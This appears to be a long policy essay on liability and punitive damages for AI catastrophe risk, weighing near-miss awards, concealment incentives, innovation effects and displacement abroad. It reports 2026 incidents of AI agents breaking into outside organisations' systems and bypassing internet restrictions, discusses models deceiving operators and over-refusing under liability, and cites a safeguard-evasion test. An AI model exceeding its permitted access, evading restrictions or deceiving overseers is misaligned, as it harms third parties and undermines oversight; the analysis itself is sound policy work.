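If CT is the harm expected before the release, the award rises as near-misses become rarer, and k stays at 1 on paper. But the threat of that award works only if the developer has enough to lose. Suppose the chance of a near-miss is one in a thousand and the developer spent $1 million. The correct award is then $100 billion, and the developer must have at least $19 billion to lose. If the near-miss is as rare as the catastrophe, the developer needs $1.9 trillion.

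Weil concedes the problem in a reply to a commenter on the forum LessWrong about "warning shots", small incidents that reveal a danger early. He writes that his framework would not work very well if warning shots are rare, or if decision-makers expect them to be rare. The framework can deter large incidents only where smaller, likelier ones are associated with them. He was not sure that any politically viable policy would do much about the remaining risks.

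Mistaken expectations alone can make the scheme fail. If managers think a near-miss with a one-in-ten chance has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, k falls to 0.01 and they spend the minimum on safety.

Some dangerous behaviour does seem to appear early and on a small scale. In 2026, AI agents entered the systems of outside organisations without permission, and the harm was small enough that a developer could pay for it. We can learn less from these incidents about the system in Weil's clinical-trial story, which waits until it can do far more damage, and little about misuse by someone who needs only one attempt.

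### Hiding small incidents

Near-miss awards also give a developer a reason to prevent or hide near-misses. It can do this without becoming any safer, for example by blocking a fault's symptoms instead of fixing the fault, or by hiding an injury. Weil acknowledges that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots while doing little about the catastrophic risk. He calls this a Goodhart problem, after the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded for changing it.

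He answers that the formula should weight elasticity heavily. In the earlier two-plaintiff example, a developer that fixed only the software error would still owe $100 million, all of it now for the deception.

This reply doesn't match the formula. Weil says in the same comment that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. But the formula divides each plaintiff's elasticity by the average, so if every injury had an elasticity of 0.2, each plaintiff's ratio would be 1 and the developer would still pay all of N.

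The difference matters when a developer can suppress a symptom cheaply. Suppose the cheapest precaution is a filter that stops an AI system's deceptions from reaching customers but leaves its tendency to deceive unchanged. The elasticity is then close to zero, so a court following Weil's comment would award almost nothing for the kind of incident that gives the strongest evidence of the danger. A court following the formula would still charge the developer for the whole of N, which makes the formula safer than the comment on this point.

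No choice of elasticity helps if the court never hears of the incident, and larger awards can give a developer a reason to conceal it. Suppose that a developer could spend $15 million to make a near-miss 90% less likely to lead to an award. If awards are correct, honesty costs the developer $20 million and concealment costs $21.3 million, so it is honest. If awards are 50% higher, honesty costs $24.5 million and concealment costs $22.7 million, so it conceals. It then expects to pay only 15% of the harm it risks, so its safety spending falls from $10 million to $3.9 million. Social cost, including the cost of concealment, rises from $20 million to $44.7 million.

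The numbers are invented, and real concealment carries risks that are hard to predict. An employee may reveal it, and a jury that learns of a cover-up will find recklessness much more easily.

A developer can legally achieve some of the same result by not looking for problems. Shavell observed that investigating a risk can create evidence against the company. Ramakrishnan adds that test results can help plaintiffs prove that the product caused the harm, and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the risk. Regulators can demand tests or reports from makers of cars and chemicals. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face no comparable regime, so they probably have even less incentive to investigate.

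Strict liability would remove only part of this incentive, and Ramakrishnan thinks it could make another part worse. If a developer lets people use a model only through its own servers, it can log what they do. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims of a later cyberattack will find it hard to prove which model the attacker used. Requiring proof of causation therefore rewards the riskier kind of release. Under strict liability, a developer would no longer have to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless, as it must under negligence.

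Weil has a partial defence, because his juries would also charge a developer for risks that it should have found. But the plaintiff has to show what the missing tests would have revealed, which is harder than presenting existing test results.

### Developers who think the risk is small

A developer may also think that catastrophe is much less likely than a court does. Even if it thinks the court's figure for N is ten times too high, it still expects to pay damages based on that figure as long as it expects near-misses to happen and juries to use the figure. Its optimism lowers k only if it also doubts that a near-miss will happen or that a jury will take the danger seriously.

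A jury could be more sceptical of the risk than the developer. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the probability that AI causes a catastrophe between 10% and 25%. A jury that thought such a catastrophe was science fiction would set N close to zero, and the developer would pay too little even if its managers were very worried.

Developers have reasons besides punitive awards to avoid a catastrophe, which could destroy the company and kill the people who run it. Suppose the $10 trillion catastrophe in the example would wipe out a developer worth $1 trillion. The developer bears a tenth of the loss itself, so even without lawsuits it has the same incentive as under a k of 0.1, and it spends $3.2 million on safety. But the more a developer underestimates the risk, the weaker this incentive is. If it thinks the catastrophe is ten times less likely than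 it really is, it acts as though k were 0.01 and spends the minimum.

Competition further weakens the incentive to be careful. Friedman quotes Elon Musk saying that he had dragged his feet on AI, then realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not". Someone who thinks this way has no selfish reason to hold back, because he expects a rival to create the same danger if he does. Trout thinks that such competition distorts safety decisions at least as much as inability to pay, and doubts that Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. That is a guess about two people, but it fits the stakes they describe in public.

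Trout also points out that good intentions would not solve the problem. If many developers act independently, the one most optimistic about the risk releases the dangerous system, and the chance of such a mistake grows with the number of developers. Research suggests that managers, like other people, may treat very small probabilities as zero, and the example's 1-in-100,000 chance may be small enough for that. Trout notes that older firms in industries that have already had disasters tend to manage such risks better, but this offers little reassurance about AI because the industry is young.

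Reputational harm is more likely to fill the gap. Ramakrishnan cites several empirical studies that found the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. He adds that negligence suits damage reputations more, since plaintiffs who must prove fault uncover more about how the company behaved. Strict liability with punitive damages might therefore lose some of the deterrence it gains from larger awards, because less of the company's conduct would come to light.

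A company's reputation gives it the most reason to avoid harm when the victims are its customers. Trout finds that market forces reinforce liability much less when the victims are outsiders, as they would be in most catastrophes. Part of the damage to a company's reputation also falls on its competitors. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. A company that shares its reputation with its rivals has less reason to protect it, though American nuclear operators did respond by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants.

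### What the 2026 incidents cost OpenAI

The incidents of 2026 allow a rough test of whether risk goes unpriced when no court has awarded punitive damages for it. In July, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit group, alleges that the agents accessed parts of the company's production infrastructure, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has a longer list that includes the software library Ruby Gems, an Australian government website that held health information, and attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The National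 Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, and OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. If a plaintiff could prove that, it would come close to meeting the recklessness test for punitive damages. But LASST wants a court order that would bar the agents from entering other people's systems without permission and make OpenAI change how it develops AI. Hugging Face, which had the most obvious claim to compensation, was not the plaintiff. LASST's claimed harm is the effort it diverted to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, and even nine times the value of that effort would be trivial for OpenAI.

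Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face incident, over its product's alleged role in self-harm and violence. In September, Uthmeier cited the agents' conduct when he asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, describes the request but reports no ruling. The injunction would almost certainly cost OpenAI more than a $90 million punitive award. It would also require OpenAI to get a third party's approval for its guardrails, whereas an award would let it pay for the risk and carry on.

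OpenAI has also imposed costs on itself. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). After another incident on September 20, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and use with outside tools for its most capable models. OpenAI then held back the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns.

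These losses suggest that a developer can bear consequences for a risk even when awards are too low. OpenAI owed no punitive damages, but it gave up training time and a release within three months of a near-miss. It may have done so partly because the incidents raised its own estimate of the danger. If so, near-misses reduce the optimism that makes awards less effective. But the length of a pause isn't tied to the size of N, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. A developer also can't respond to incidents it hasn't noticed, and Uthmeier says that several dozen took place without OpenAI's knowledge.

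## Awards that are too high, and the benefits they may suppress

High awards do the most harm when they stop a project that would have helped other people far more than it helped the developer. Scholars disagree about whether courts should lower awards to avoid this.

### What a developer earns and what other people gain

A company decides whether to launch a product by comparing its own gains with its own costs. Under strict liability with correct awards, its costs include all the harm the product risks. But its gains don't include all the good the product does, because customers usually pay less than it is worth to them and people who never buy it may also benefit. The company therefore turns down some projects that would leave society better off.

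The earlier project, worth $15 million to the developer and $50 million to everyone else, is one of these. Under correct awards the developer expects to bear $20 million, so it drops the project, and society loses a net gain of $45 million. Under a negligence rule with a clear standard, the developer would bear only the $10 million cost of safety work and go ahead.

Ramakrishnan makes this a central part of his case for negligence. He thinks the point applies especially to general-purpose AI models, because general-purpose technologies such as computers and the internet tend to spread their benefits widely. He draws on Hylton's *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), in which the choice of rule depends on whether people impose similar risks on one another and on how much of an activity's benefit, as well as its risk, falls on outsiders. On this view, strict liability suits activities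 that do outsiders far more harm than good, and negligence suits activities where the two are roughly in balance.

Innovators seem to keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept 2% or 3% of the social gains from new technology in the second half of the twentieth century. At 3%, a product worth $15 million to its maker would be worth $500 million to society.

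In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Felix Eggers and colleagues estimate the value of AI chatbots to users through online experiments that offered American adults money to give up the tools for a month. In March 2026 users wanted $124.50 on average, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. In a separate calculation for 2024, Collis compared $97 billion of value to American users with about $7 billion of revenue from them, and concluded that consumers had received about 93% of the gains.

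That percentage is uncertain. The median user in March 2026 wanted only $11.40 to give up the tools. In Collis's figures, 44% of users would have given them up for a dollar, while 12% would not have done so for $400, so most of the total comes from a minority whose answers are the hardest to check. Revenue has also grown very quickly since 2024, and the surveys leave out what businesses and people in other countries gain. Users probably receive most of the benefit, but they would not lose all of it if one developer withdrew a model, since many could switch to a rival's.

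A small share doesn't mean that awards stop many projects, either. In the model, a project worth $30 million to the developer goes ahead under both negligence and correct awards, even if it brings other people $1 billion. One worth $5 million goes ahead under neither, because the safety work alone costs more than that. The choice of rule matters only for projects worth between $10 million and $20 million to the developer. The share that innovators keep therefore helps in estimating how much society loses when a project stops, but is little help in estimating how often projects stop.

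### Products, answers and weights that developers might hold back

Most of Ramakrishnan's examples involve smaller decisions than whether to release a model. Suppose a company could earn as much from selling to businesses as from a consumer chatbot. Some consumers have mental-health problems, so the chatbot would bring more lawsuits, and the company might choose the business market even if consumers would have gained more. A negligence standard would reduce this distortion but not remove it.

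Liability could also change what a model tells people. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose a million people ask, a good answer is worth $2 to each, and one person uses the information to injure himself, at a cost of $500,000. Society is $1.5 million better off if the model answers. But if the developer earns a cent per answer, it gains $10,000 and owes $500,000, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, it would pay only if answering had been unjustified.

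A medical chatbot that diagnoses patients correctly more often than the alternative will still sometimes suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and a patient may die as a result. A strictly liable developer pays damages for that death but receives nothing for the patients the chatbot saved. Anthropic seems to have this problem in mind in the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company wants its model, Claude, to give people real information instead of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

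The gap between a developer's gains and everyone else's is widest when the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. The developer earns nothing from most uses, while the benefits go to independent safety researchers, people who want to keep their data private, and companies that would otherwise depend on a few large suppliers. A strictly liable developer might owe damages for harm done by any of these users, or by someone who had retrained the model badly. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and doubts that any court would make the original developer pay for the misdiagnoses. On the other hand, developers have a reason to publish because it is hard to trace an attack to a published model.

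Courts applying negligence law have ways to protect useful activities. American courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan wants judges to use similar no-duty rulings to dismiss weak cases against AI developers early. Judges might protect developers too much, but under strict liability they would have no comparable tool.

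### Subsidies in place of lighter liability

The traditional answer to worries about lost activity is that a business should close if it can't pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan quotes an English judge who said this in 1880 about the owners of dangerous machines. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, agrees that when strict liability reduces an activity, some of that activity was normally not worth doing. But he accepts that the argument needs changing when the activity also benefits outsiders.

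His example is a firm that uses explosives to clear building sites. Each job does $5,000 of harm to others and brings them $1,000 of benefits, perhaps because it gives work to people who would otherwise be unemployed. The firm should therefore pay $4,000 a job. Under strict liability it pays $5,000, so it does too little blasting. A careful firm pays nothing under negligence, so it does too much. Combining strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy per job would bring the firm's payment to $4,000.

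In this example, strict liability differs from the correct charge by $1,000 and negligence by $4,000. Negligence comes closer only when the external benefit is more than half of the harm. Shavell concedes that larger external benefits favour negligence if the government pays no subsidy. If an AI release leaves $10 million of expected harm and brings others $50 million, the correct charge is negative, and the developer should receive $40 million. Strict liability is then off by $50 million and negligence by $40 million.

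Weil also prefers subsidies. He proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such support. He thinks letting developers escape some of the cost of their risks makes sense only if full liability would reduce the benefits to outsiders by more than it reduced the risk to them, and the government had no more precise way to reward those benefits. If developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, liability mostly pushes them to make their systems safer.

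The model supports his view on targeting. A subsidy of $5 million would be just enough to persuade the developer to take on the $15 million project, with the full $10 million of safety work. Cutting awards to 56% of the correct amount would also persuade it, but the developer would then spend only $7.5 million on safety, and social cost would rise slightly, from $20 million to $20.8 million. The larger problem is that cutting awards saves developers more on more dangerous projects. If the project were four times as risky at every level of safety spending, the same cut would save the developer $10 million instead of $5 million, however little good the project did.

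Ramakrishnan replies that governments would struggle to work out the right subsidy even for cars, whose benefits are familiar. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, let alone value them. He also argues that a general subsidy would not change detailed decisions. In the example about medicine doses, a developer that received $1 million whatever its model did would still lose $490,000 by letting it answer. A payment of 50 cents per answer would change the decision, but the government would have to identify which answers deserved it. Ramakrishnan expects no legislature to create such a scheme soon, and until one does, he thinks courts have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities with large external benefits.

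The government could also provide a subsidy after the harm by paying part of the damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this would amount to a public compensation scheme for AI injuries, and that requiring victims to win a lawsuit first would be needlessly roundabout.

He is right that a flat subsidy does not help with the medicine question, for the same reason that a flat error in damages does not change safety spending. Weil's reply works better for whole projects, such as a medical model that would never earn enough to cover its liability. For everyday answers, the practical choice is between strict liability, which makes models refuse too often, and a negligence standard, which courts would have to apply to a technology they understand poorly.

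### How much of this reaches awards for catastrophe risk

The medicine and diagnosis examples concern compensatory damages for ordinary injuries. Weil's version of strict liability would cover those injuries too, so the worry applies to that part of his proposal. His punitive damages are narrower because they apply only to uninsurable harm, and telling someone the safe dose of a painkiller adds almost nothing to N.

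Refusing such questions also wouldn't save the developer much in punitive damages. If juries use expected harm for CT in Weil's formula, the developer's expected bill is N whether or not it refuses. If they use the harm actually done, refusing saves money only when it leaves so few injuries that the developer might not be sued.

The awards would matter most for knowledge that is both useful and dangerous, such as how to alter viruses or find flaws in software. Developers already hold some of this back. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model. Awards for catastrophe risk would strengthen the incentive to restrict answers, which would hinder vaccine researchers and security staff who ask the same questions for good reasons.

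Ramakrishnan considers a rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities and finds it hard to define. He compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws in simple code. The only important difference he sees is how much harm each is likely to do, and negligence cases already require that kind of judgement. Weil's formula avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a list of dangerous capabilities. If a model can only find flaws in simple code, N is small and so is the award.

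Ramakrishnan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that as powerful hacking tools become common, publishing one more may help defenders more than attackers. Suppose that a release adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and also lets defenders fix flaws that carried a 3-in-100,000 chance of one. The expected loss from catastrophes falls by $200 million. But Weil's formula adds up only the harm that the developer's conduct risks, so N is $100 million and the developer faces a penalty for a release that reduces the expected loss. A jury could subtract the catastrophes that the release would prevent, but they would be at least as hard to estimate as the ones it might cause.

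An expected award the size of the one in the worked example would hardly affect a large developer's decision to release. After the right amount of safety work, the developer in that example expects to pay $10 million in punitive damages, while Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026 was about $65 billion. The expected award becomes comparable to revenue only if the risk is much greater. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, N is $10 billion. A developer might well cancel that release, and society should want it cancelled unless outsiders stand to gain billions from it.

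### Fears of a wider chill

Some critics worry more about what American courts do once lawsuits succeed than about any one formula. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the law has very often partly protected innovative technologies from liability. His examples are covid vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone towers and online platforms. Software has mostly escaped tort law because it is intangible and because its makers disclaim responsibility in their contracts. Ball thinks losing this protection could bring the industry's dynamism to a halt.

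Ball's list doesn't show that the protection caused the innovation. Governments may grant waivers to technologies that already look valuable, and plenty of protected industries produce little that is new. One reader also objected that contracts can't settle what a developer owes a stranger who never signed one, and most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers. Ball excludes disasters such as an accidental pandemic from the contract-based system he proposes, though he too doubts that liability alone makes managers give them much attention.

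In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* on The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh worries about the cost of lawsuits over chatbots that invent damaging claims about real people. Once some plaintiffs win, he expects many weaker lawsuits, each expensive to defend even if the company wins. Juries will sometimes believe the wrong expert. He expects companies to limit what their models say about real people, which would also make accurate information harder to find. The richest companies could insure themselves, but new competitors might be unable to buy insurance and might never enter the market.

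Volokh acknowledges that critics have raised the same worry about many other industries, and that American courts have generally allowed the lawsuits anyway, on the theory that the threat of liability pushes inventors to make products safer. He calls the decision hard. His argument about new competitors also applies to near-miss awards, although a startup's small assets limit how much any judgment can deter it.

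Weil responds to a similar concern in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. Frazier supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI rules, partly because he thought differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers. Weil answers that strict liability avoids most of the confusion from differing rules, because a company has the same task everywhere, to make its system safe enough to be worth the liability. He adds that if AI is as promising as he and Frazier both believe, companies will still have very strong incentives to invest in it after they pay for its risks.

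That reply works for the industry as a whole. Ramakrishnan reports that the leading companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on next-generation systems, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to keep too little of the gains. It works less well for projects with small profits and large external benefits, such as publishing model weights or diagnosing rare diseases, because a developer may have no commercial reason to take on the liability for them, even if AI is enormously promising overall.

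### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied the effect of liability on innovation mainly in older industries. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturing firms' expected liability costs with their spending on research and development (R&D) and the number of new products they introduced. Higher liability costs went with more innovation where those costs were low to moderate, but with less where they were very high. At the average cost in the sample, liability raised R&D intensity by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to make them safer.

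The finding fits the idea that liability has a useful range and a harmful one, but it is limited evidence of cause. Firms that launch many untested products may attract more lawsuits as a result, which would make liability look better for innovation than it is. More research also doesn't always benefit society, since some of it may go toward precautions that cost more than they save. And the study can't show where the harmful range would begin for an AI developer, whose business looks little like twentieth-century manufacturing.

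Around 1990, many American patients sued over failed jaw and breast implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued the large chemical companies that had supplied its raw materials. Suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for implants then fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices.

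This is better evidence of causation, because the surge in lawsuits did not result from a change in how inventive the implant makers were. But some inventors may have moved from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the difference between them. The study also doesn't measure whether the missing implants would have done more good than harm, because a patent count is the same whether the lost patent was for a heart valve or for a copy of the jaw implant that had injured people.

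The implant suppliers are the most useful comparison for AI. They earned very little from implants and could lose a great deal in court, so it was easy for them to leave the market. A company that publishes model weights for free is in much the same position, while one that sells access to its model has far more to lose by withdrawing. Ramakrishnan cites a 2012 decision in which California's highest court recognized the suppliers' problem, doubting that a company selling harmless parts could insure against the unknowable hazards of every product that might contain them.

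An earlier study by Galasso and Luo suggests that liability can instead encourage innovation. After American states limited the liability of healthcare providers, inventors in those states filed fewer patents for medical devices. A likely reason is that doctors who faced fewer lawsuits had less need for devices that reduce injuries. High awards for AI catastrophe risk could likewise increase demand for safety tools, although no one has measured whether they would.

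People who fear liability cite vaccines most often. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine raised prices and drove manufacturers out of the market. A 1986 federal law moved most claims over childhood vaccines to a programme that pays victims without proof of fault, funded by a tax on each dose. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who concludes that the law revived the market, as research flourished, new vaccines won approval and prices partly stabilised.

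Engstrom's account compares the industry before and after the law, but other things changed in the same years. New laboratory methods made new vaccines possible, and the federal government began buying many more doses for children. Under the law, manufacturers exchanged unpredictable lawsuits for a fixed charge that covers compensation, so the recovery is better evidence of the effect of uncertainty and litigation than of the effect of paying for harm. For punitive damages based on N, this suggests that a developer could tolerate a large but predictable charge better than a smaller one that varied with the jury.

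Contraceptives provide weaker evidence. According to an article by Viscusi, a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report concluded that the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe in developing new contraceptives, partly because of liability costs. He adds that the manufacturer G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year on lawsuits that it won. European countries also approved drugs differently, which may explain some of the gap.

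Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, recommended that the law spell out what behaviour warrants punitive damages. Weil's proposal would make that clearer, since any conduct that carried uninsurable risk would qualify, but it would make the size of the award much harder to predict.

The decline in American light aircraft production shows how easily liability can be blamed for a decline that also had other causes. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 light aircraft in 1978 and about 930 in 1994. Cessna stopped making single-engine piston planes in 1986 and blamed liability costs. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. By 2000 shipments had roughly tripled, to about 2,800, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Fuel prices, interest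 rates and competition from the thousands of older planes still flying had also hurt sales, and the new law did little about any of these.

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the law's age limit for a more careful study of safety, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). They looked at what happened when an aircraft turned 18 and its manufacturer could no longer be sued over it. Accidents became less likely. Owners and pilots, who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, seem to have taken more care. Some of the liability had therefore been making aircraft accidents more common. That result is unlikely to carry over to an AI catastrophe, because almost none of the victims could do anything to prevent it.

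As of late 2026, no study appears to have measured how liability affects AI developers, and the indirect evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI had launched a health product by January 2026 while facing lawsuits over users' suicides, so the threat of liability did not keep it out of a risky consumer market. But Ramakrishnan cites a news report from the same month that AI companies avoid saying how good their chatbots are at diagnosis. Fear of lawsuits could explain that, but so could the rules on medical devices. Galasso and Luo were able to compare implants with devices that the lawsuits had not affected. Researchers would struggle to find a similar comparison for AI, because the leading developers sell the same models in every state, so a stricter rule in one state would affect all the leading developers at once.

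## Whether high awards move AI work to less careful developers

When a high award stops a project, another developer may take up the same work. If that developer is less careful, the award could raise the risk of catastrophe. Critics of liability say the work could move abroad, to developers that American courts can't reach, or to domestic firms with so little money that nobody gains much by suing them.

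### How much work can move before the total risk rises

Suppose developers at home do a fixed amount of risky work, and call its total risk 1. Higher awards cut the risk of each unit of work that stays to c. A share s of the work moves to developers whose risk per unit is r. The total is then (1 − s)c + sr, which is below 1 only if

s < (1 − c)/(r − c)

If awards halve the risk at home, c is 0.5. If developers elsewhere are three times as risky as home developers were before the change, total risk falls as long as less than 20% of the work moves. If they are 1.5 times as risky, the limit is 50%. If they are no riskier than home developers were, total risk can't rise however much work moves.

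Displacement counts much more heavily against raising awards above the correct level than against having them at all. In the running example, correct awards cut a developer's expected harm from $100 million to $10 million. If a country goes from no awards to correct ones, a foreign developer that faces no liability still leaves $100 million of expected harm, the same as home developers did before. So r is 1, and displacement can't leave the world at greater risk than it was without awards. If the country then raises awards to four times the correct level, home developers cut their expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, so c is 0.5. But the foreign developer is ten times as risky as home developers were under correct awards, so r is 10 and the limit on s drops to about 5%.

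The condition assumes that all the work continues somewhere. If 10% of it stops, the limit at r = 3 rises from 20% to 22%. If a Chinese laboratory would train a dangerous model whether or not an American one withdrew, the customers who switch to it may add little to the risk, at least where the danger comes more from the model's existence than from its number of users. But their money helps pay for the next model.

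### What American courts can reach abroad

The law that governs liability for harm generally depends on where the injury happens, whereas a pollution permit binds a factory where it stands. If a chatbot injures someone in Ohio, a court will generally apply Ohio law regardless of where the developer trained the model. A company that moved its offices and computers to Canada but kept its American customers would still owe the same damages for injuring them.

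Moving reduces what a developer expects to pay in punitive damages only if the harm moves too, or if the developer has nothing in the United States for a court to seize. Suppose a developer sells mainly to customers in other countries, and its near-misses happen in the United States in proportion to its business there. Suppose also that American juries set its awards as they do for everyone else, and it pays them. If a tenth of its business is American, it expects to pay a tenth of what a wholly American developer would. The table compares such developers, facing awards four times too high, with home developers facing correct awards.

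| Share of business in the United States | Expected harm ($ million) | r | Limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 10 | 1 | none |
| A tenth | 16 | 1.6 | 46% |
| A hundredth | 50 | 5 | 11% |
| None | 100 | 10 | 5% |

Moving AI work to a foreign developer with substantial American sales is fairly safe, because American awards make that developer more careful too. The concern is work that moves to developers with few or no American customers.

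Even a developer with American customers may escape a lawsuit. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a New Jersey worker who hurt his hand in a British machine could not sue its maker in New Jersey, because the maker had not aimed its sales at that state. Chinese AI companies can raise similar objections. Lawyers for the Chinese developer MiniMax accepted service of an American lawsuit but kept the right to argue that the court had no power over the company, according to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, which is a weak source because it relies on chatbots for its text.

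A plaintiff who wins can collect from whatever the company has in the United States, such as bank accounts, computers and payments due from customers. For anything more, she must ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and many foreign courts won't enforce punitive damages. In 1992, Germany's highest civil court refused to enforce the $400,000 in punitive damages in a California judgment. Japan's Supreme Court also refused to enforce punitive damages in 1997. In guidance from the end of 2021, China's Supreme People's Court allowed judges to refuse the part of a foreign award that clearly exceeds the plaintiff's actual loss. In the worked example, the plaintiffs would collect $10 million of a $1.01 billion judgment.

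Weil concedes that tort law alone doesn't solve this problem. He suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but he accepts that this may not be feasible. The treaty would have to go further than the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which already applies in the European Union and lets courts refuse to enforce any damages that don't compensate for actual loss.

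Plaintiffs who can't sue a foreign developer in American courts may be able to sue an American company that used its model. Weil told Filan that when one company builds a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it, an injured person could potentially sue all three. In most states, he said, she could collect the whole judgment from any one of them, which would then have to recover the others' shares. An American company that built a product on a Chinese model might therefore have to pay the Chinese developer's share as well as its own, which would give it a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. This works only if the American company is itself liable. Under Weil's regime it would be strictly liable only if its own part in the chain was abnormally dangerous. Otherwise the plaintiff would have to prove negligence. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the Chinese developer's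 share would go unpaid.

Models with published weights are the hardest case. A foreign developer that lets anyone download its model for free may have no American customers, no American assets and no contract with the person who misuses it. American awards would have almost no effect on that developer, yet they could still discourage American developers from publishing weights. For models of this kind, s could be large.

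Weil describes an effect that runs the other way. If Meta published a model's weights and Chinese laboratories learned enough from them to catch up, OpenAI might feel pressure to move faster and take less care. An award that made Meta keep its weights private could therefore also slow its foreign rivals, though that would not be its purpose. If Meta did publish the weights and OpenAI's system then did harm, no court would hold Meta liable, because the link is too indirect. Weil thinks this gap in liability may justify regulating the release of weights directly.

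AI work can also reach other developers through theft. Weil points out that a company may be unable to defend its models against a foreign government's hackers, however much it would owe for the consequences. He thinks the company's own government may have to help secure the most advanced models.

### How much riskier the other developers are

Two things determine r: how careful the other developers are, and how dangerous their models would be if everyone took the same care.

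The clearest published comparison of developers' care is probably *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. When its testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. If the ratio of those rates were the ratio of risks, r would be about 12 and s could be at most about 4%. But a model that answers a malicious question doesn't necessarily help much with a catastrophe, and the test doesn't measure whether a system might deceive the people who run it. The testers also work for a government that wants American models to win customers, and developers have since replaced the tested models.

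A developer's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and put the Chinese developers it graded in the D range, but the American companies Meta and xAI got Ds too. The index mostly grades what companies disclose and promise, so a secretive company does badly even if its engineers are cautious. Still, if high awards moved work from Anthropic to Meta, safety could suffer as much as if the work had gone to China, though American courts could charge Meta for the risk.

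Since 2023 China has also required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, though the rules deal largely with what the models may say. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, signed the safety commitments that governments arranged at the 2024 Seoul summit. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 came from American developers. Because r is measured against the home developers' risk, it gets smaller the worse their record looks.

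The capability gap lowers r for now. Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on a mix of tests, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a 58 on its index in late September 2026. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed that its own model scored 46.3 and led those with published weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). The index measures general ability, which is only loosely related to the ability to cause a catastrophe, and a gap in points doesn't convert precisely into a lead in months.

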